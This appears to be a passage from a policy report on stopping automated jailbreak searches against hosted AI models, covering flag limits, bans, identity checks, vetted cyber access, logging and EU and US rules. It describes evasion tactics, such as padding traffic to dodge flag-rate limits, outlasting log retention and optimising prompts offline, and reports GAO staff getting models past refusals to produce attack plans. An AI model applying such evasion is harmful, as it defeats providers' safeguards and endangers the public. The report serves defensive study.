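|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional user | 50 | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Invoice company | 20,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| Security firm testing its own software | 500 | 5% | 25 |
| Automated jailbreak search | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

A limit of 20 flags a day would catch the search, but it would also catch the security firm and, on about half of all days, the invoice company. A 10% limit on the share of flagged requests would catch only the search. To stay under it, the attacker would have to add more than 4,000 harmless requests to the 1,000 in the search. If the account also had a daily request cap, this padding would slow the search to less than a fifth of its speed. Rate limits and flag counts therefore work better together than alone.

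The security firm's flags are another case of correlated failure. A filter can have a low average false-positive rate and still repeatedly flag a small group of people because of their work. Google's probe for hacking requests wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short requests. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a customer who pays £90 a month describes getting regular cybersecurity flags while auditing their own code, and now worries that any security question could lead to a ban.

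In a long search, replacing banned accounts can cost far more than the requests. If a provider closes an account after ten flags and the filter blocks half of the attacker's requests, each account lasts about 20 requests, so a search of 660,000 requests would need about 33,000 accounts. Even at $1 per account, that would cost $33,000, a hundred times the institute's bill for requests. The institute's accounts were exempt from bans, so it didn't measure how much bans would have slowed its search.

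The same rule would probably not stop a ten-query attack. Even if the filter blocked the first nine, the attacker's account would still be open when the tenth succeeded.

GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is the closest thing to a field test. In spring 2026, GAO, the watchdog of the US Congress, asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning physical attacks. Its prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, but its staff got past them with common techniques. Each platform produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours.

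GAO's summary groups refusals, removals and suspensions together, so it isn't clear whether a suspension ever interrupted the work. The test also used only one scenario per platform, and a search with thousands of requests would have triggered many more flags. The test is still good evidence that enforcement can be too slow to stop a few determined people.

### Identity checks

Bans work better if a banned person can't easily open another account. In April 2025, OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations that use its models through the API, the interface for software developers. Each identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. The company blamed "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its rules, according to the trade site Biometric Update.

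The current rule seems stricter. OpenAI lets a person verify only one account or organisation, and may block anyone who tries to verify more. The person needs an original government-issued document, a device that can photograph it clearly and, if asked, a selfie. An organisation may have to provide business documents, which OpenAI can check against official registration or tax records.

Identity checks would make 33,000 verified accounts very hard to obtain, though not impossible for a group that can buy or borrow other people's identities. They matter less for attacks that need only a few accounts, and they do nothing to protect models that customers can use without them. OpenAI's instructions cover what applicants must provide but include no estimate of how much misuse the checks prevent.

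### Vetted access for sensitive work

A provider can also use identity checks to decide who gets fewer refusals. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted security researchers more capable and permissive models than ordinary customers get. The screening for individuals includes a government ID check and "know-your-customer" checks like those at a bank, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

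Applicants also need a paid plan and a physical security key, which protects the account if someone steals the password. Otherwise, a thief could use a vetted account to get help that is unavailable to ordinary accounts. The deadline for using a key seems to have moved, or to differ between models. OpenAI announced 1 June 2026 for its most permissive cyber models, Biometric Update reported 1 September, and OpenAI's help page lists 1 October for existing members. Members who miss the deadline return to standard access.

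Organisations have a separate process, with a list of approved users and a limit on usage or spending. Their contract with OpenAI allows only defensive, authorised security work by their own staff. Individuals, too, may target only what they own, operate or have explicit permission to test.

This approach addresses a weakness that Talos found in hackers' logs, which showed models often accepting false claims of permission. An optimiser can keep rewriting a claim in a prompt until the model accepts it, but rewriting the prompt doesn't change a permission stored in the provider's account records. A vetted person can still lie about a particular target, so the provider has to keep monitoring vetted users.

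Vetting also turns away some legitimate users. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that OpenAI refused them access even though they had passed the identity check, and that support staff said they couldn't escalate the case. Anthropic's verification programme had accepted the same person immediately. Two forum complaints can't show how common such mistakes are, and OpenAI's conditions for its programme don't include an error rate or any measured reduction in misuse.

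*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a broader version, in which a model would give different answers to different kinds of verified user. For example, a verified biologist might get more detail than an anonymous user. The paper leaves the verification method and the risk categories to future work, so the claim in its title goes beyond what anyone has tested.

Vetted access seems best suited to tasks few people need help with, such as writing attack code or handling dangerous viruses. It offers much less protection against phishing and disinformation, because millions of people ask models to write persuasive emails and political posts, and a provider could hardly ask them all for professional credentials.

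### What to log

A log can help staff reconstruct an automated search, find the prompt that worked and see who else used it. It doesn't stop an attack by itself.

| Field | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Account | Links one customer's requests and shows which other accounts sent the same prompt |
| Time | Puts the versions in order and reveals automated speed |
| Prompt, including the system prompt | Shows what changed between versions |
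| Answer | Shows whether the attacker got anything harmful |
| Filter verdict and score | Shows when blocked versions began to get through |
| Model and filter version | Lets staff repeat the request under the same conditions |

An investigator could start from one blocked request and look for similar prompts, including those from other accounts. Sorted by time, the prompts might change slightly from one to the next while the filter's score gradually falls. The investigator could then search all recent traffic for the first version that got through, because someone may optimise a prompt on one account and use it on another, or sell it.

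If a log doesn't record the filter version, staff may credit the attacker with a breakthrough when a prompt suddenly succeeds only because the provider loosened a threshold. Staff also need the model's answer in the log to tell a real jailbreak from a prompt that passed the filter but was refused by the model.

The target model's log also contains only the prompt versions sent to that model, and the optimiser and judge may run elsewhere. If the attacker uses the same provider for all three, requests to the optimiser and judge may reveal the purpose of the run more clearly than the jailbreak attempts do, because they can include instructions to rewrite a refused prompt or to score how dangerous an answer is.

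An optimisation tool could record that purpose directly. For each run, it could save

- the scoring function and any written instructions to the judge
- the starting prompt, test tasks, target model and query budget
- every candidate prompt, with the version it came from, its score and whether the program kept it.

*Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's logging rules, similarly suggests giving each model training run a unique identifier so that developers can later reconstruct the whole process. Doing the same for prompt optimisation would take little extra work, because the program already has all the information.

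The scoring function would be the most informative entry in a log. An optimiser for sorting email and one for jailbreaking can send equally repetitive traffic, but only the jailbreaking optimiser gives points for dangerous answers. An honest company could use its log to appeal against a mistaken ban or to check whether someone had tampered with the feedback. Such tampering can make an ordinary optimiser produce unsafe prompts.

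Nobody appears to have tested such records as a defence against misuse, and they would be easy to avoid. Much of the software is open source, so an attacker could delete the logging code or enter a false purpose. The records would be more reliable if a cloud service ran the optimiser and kept them, but an attacker could still run a copy of the software on their own computer.

### Privacy and retention

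A complete log of prompts and answers also records people's illnesses, legal problems and business plans, and nearly all of these people will have done nothing wrong. GovAI notes that monitoring can compromise privacy, and a log adds the risk that somebody steals it or uses it for another purpose.

Deleting logs sooner reduces that risk but makes slow searches harder to see. Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 requests a day for 660 days and the provider keeps logs for 30 days. An investigator would see at most 30,000 of the 660,000 requests, or about 5%. Six months of logs would cover a little over a quarter. A strict rate limit can therefore make a search harder to reconstruct by spreading it over a longer period than the logs cover.

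One compromise is to delete ordinary conversations quickly and keep flagged ones for longer, with access limited to trained investigators. This would preserve most of a search that set off many flags. But it could miss the prompt that finally worked, because the filter wouldn't have flagged it. To keep that prompt, the provider would need to find and save related requests before the ordinary deletion date, which it could do with a monitor that groups similar requests.

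Some businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts or answers after replying. Companies that handle medical or legal records often have good reason to want this. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, and the provider might be able to keep a count of flags without storing any text. But a monitor can't compare a new request with earlier ones, and staff can't go back and read the prompts from an optimisation search that nobody noticed at the time.

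A provider could require these customers to keep their own logs and hand them over after an incident. This would protect privacy better than storing the logs centrally, but it would be useless if the customer was the attacker. It might help more when someone has stolen an honest customer's account.

### Logging duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and border control, and some systems connected with products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Misuse alone doesn't make a general chatbot high-risk, so the logging requirement doesn't automatically apply to the services that jailbreak searches usually target.

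*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. *Article 19* requires the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, and requires them to monitor it and report serious incidents.

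These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Connected with a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is meant for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

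Even then, a company might comply without keeping enough to reconstruct a prompt search. Article 12 sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. That list includes the time of each use and the people who checked the result, which help little in finding a jailbreak. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* reports that logs today typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. According to the paper, these are not enough to understand how people and AI work together. They would be much more useful for reconstructing a search, provided the logs also recorded the account and the filter's decision.

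Annex III also covers AI systems intended to influence how people vote, which could include the software behind some influence operations. But covert operators are unlikely to keep six months of logs that a regulator could use as evidence against them. The duty to keep logs may be more useful against companies that openly sell such software.

Data-protection law still applies to the logs. The legal blog datenschutz notizen treats the six-month minimum as a baseline for how long to keep them. A company that wants to keep personal data for years in case it reveals a slow attack would need a separate justification.

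The 2026 regulation deals more directly with one narrow kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned the sale of AI systems that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. The explanatory text mentions usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards, and says providers are expected to respond when people get around them. These rules could cover a jailbreak search for such images, but not one for phishing emails or propaganda.

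### US guidance

Official US guidance is voluntary. The document closest to this problem is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's January 2025 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which covers large general-purpose models that could threaten public safety or national security. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, describes it as a set of voluntary practices for identifying, measuring and reducing those risks. Consultation closed on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists the draft's status as "processing consultation".

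NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises developers to monitor for unexpected activity, secure their monitors and keep evidence. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the advanced AI systems it covers. The guidance is about agents that break their operator's rules without instructions during training or testing. It excludes actions directed by an operator or an attacker, so it does not cover a customer who runs a jailbreak search.

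The same advice on evidence would suit customer misuse, but NIST hasn't yet adapted it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, covers harm from misuse and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. It also says that developers, deployers and users need a clearer division of responsibility. For now, each US provider largely decides for itself which fields to log and what to do when an account is flagged too often.

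### Models on the attacker's own machine

None of these controls applies to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. The attacker needs no account, can make as many tries as the hardware allows and doesn't have to keep a log. The developer can't ban the user or retrain a filter on a copy it no longer controls. If the attacker rents a computer or uses a hosted copy of the model, the hosting company may be able to impose limits, but the attacker can move to another host or buy a graphics card.

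When someone has a copy of a model's weights, the only safeguards that still apply are those built into the model. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* discusses two, safety training and removing dangerous material from the data before training. An attacker can undo safety training. Removing data may work better for rare technical knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, but it can't do much about phishing or propaganda, because a model that can write a polite request from a colleague can also write a fraudulent one.

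Open models limit what stricter rules at commercial providers can achieve. Someone who wants deceptive text can use an open model to write it, optimise the prompts and simulate the audience, and the commercial providers will see nothing. Strict controls matter more when an attacker needs to get past a particular company's agent or needs something only a closed model offers, such as stronger hacking skills. Even then, the attacker may be able to do most of the search offline and send only the best candidates to the real target.

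Deceptive messages still have to reach people, and the companies that deliver them have their own rate limits, bans and logs. An email provider can slow down a new sender, as Gmail did to the bulk-mail operation in the Talos logs. A social network can link accounts that post at the same times, whichever model wrote the posts. These companies can also see what happened after the text was sent or posted, which the model's developer can't.

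Mail system operators have the best chance of noticing an optimiser when it tests messages on real people, because comparing similar messages takes thousands of recipients and each message passes through a mail system. They would get no such warning if the optimiser used simulated readers.

For the messages that still get through, recipients have to rely on measures that work however well a message is written, such as passkeys, checks on unusual payments and email agents that ask for confirmation before sending a password. These measures work even if nobody knows which model wrote the message or how many versions came before it.
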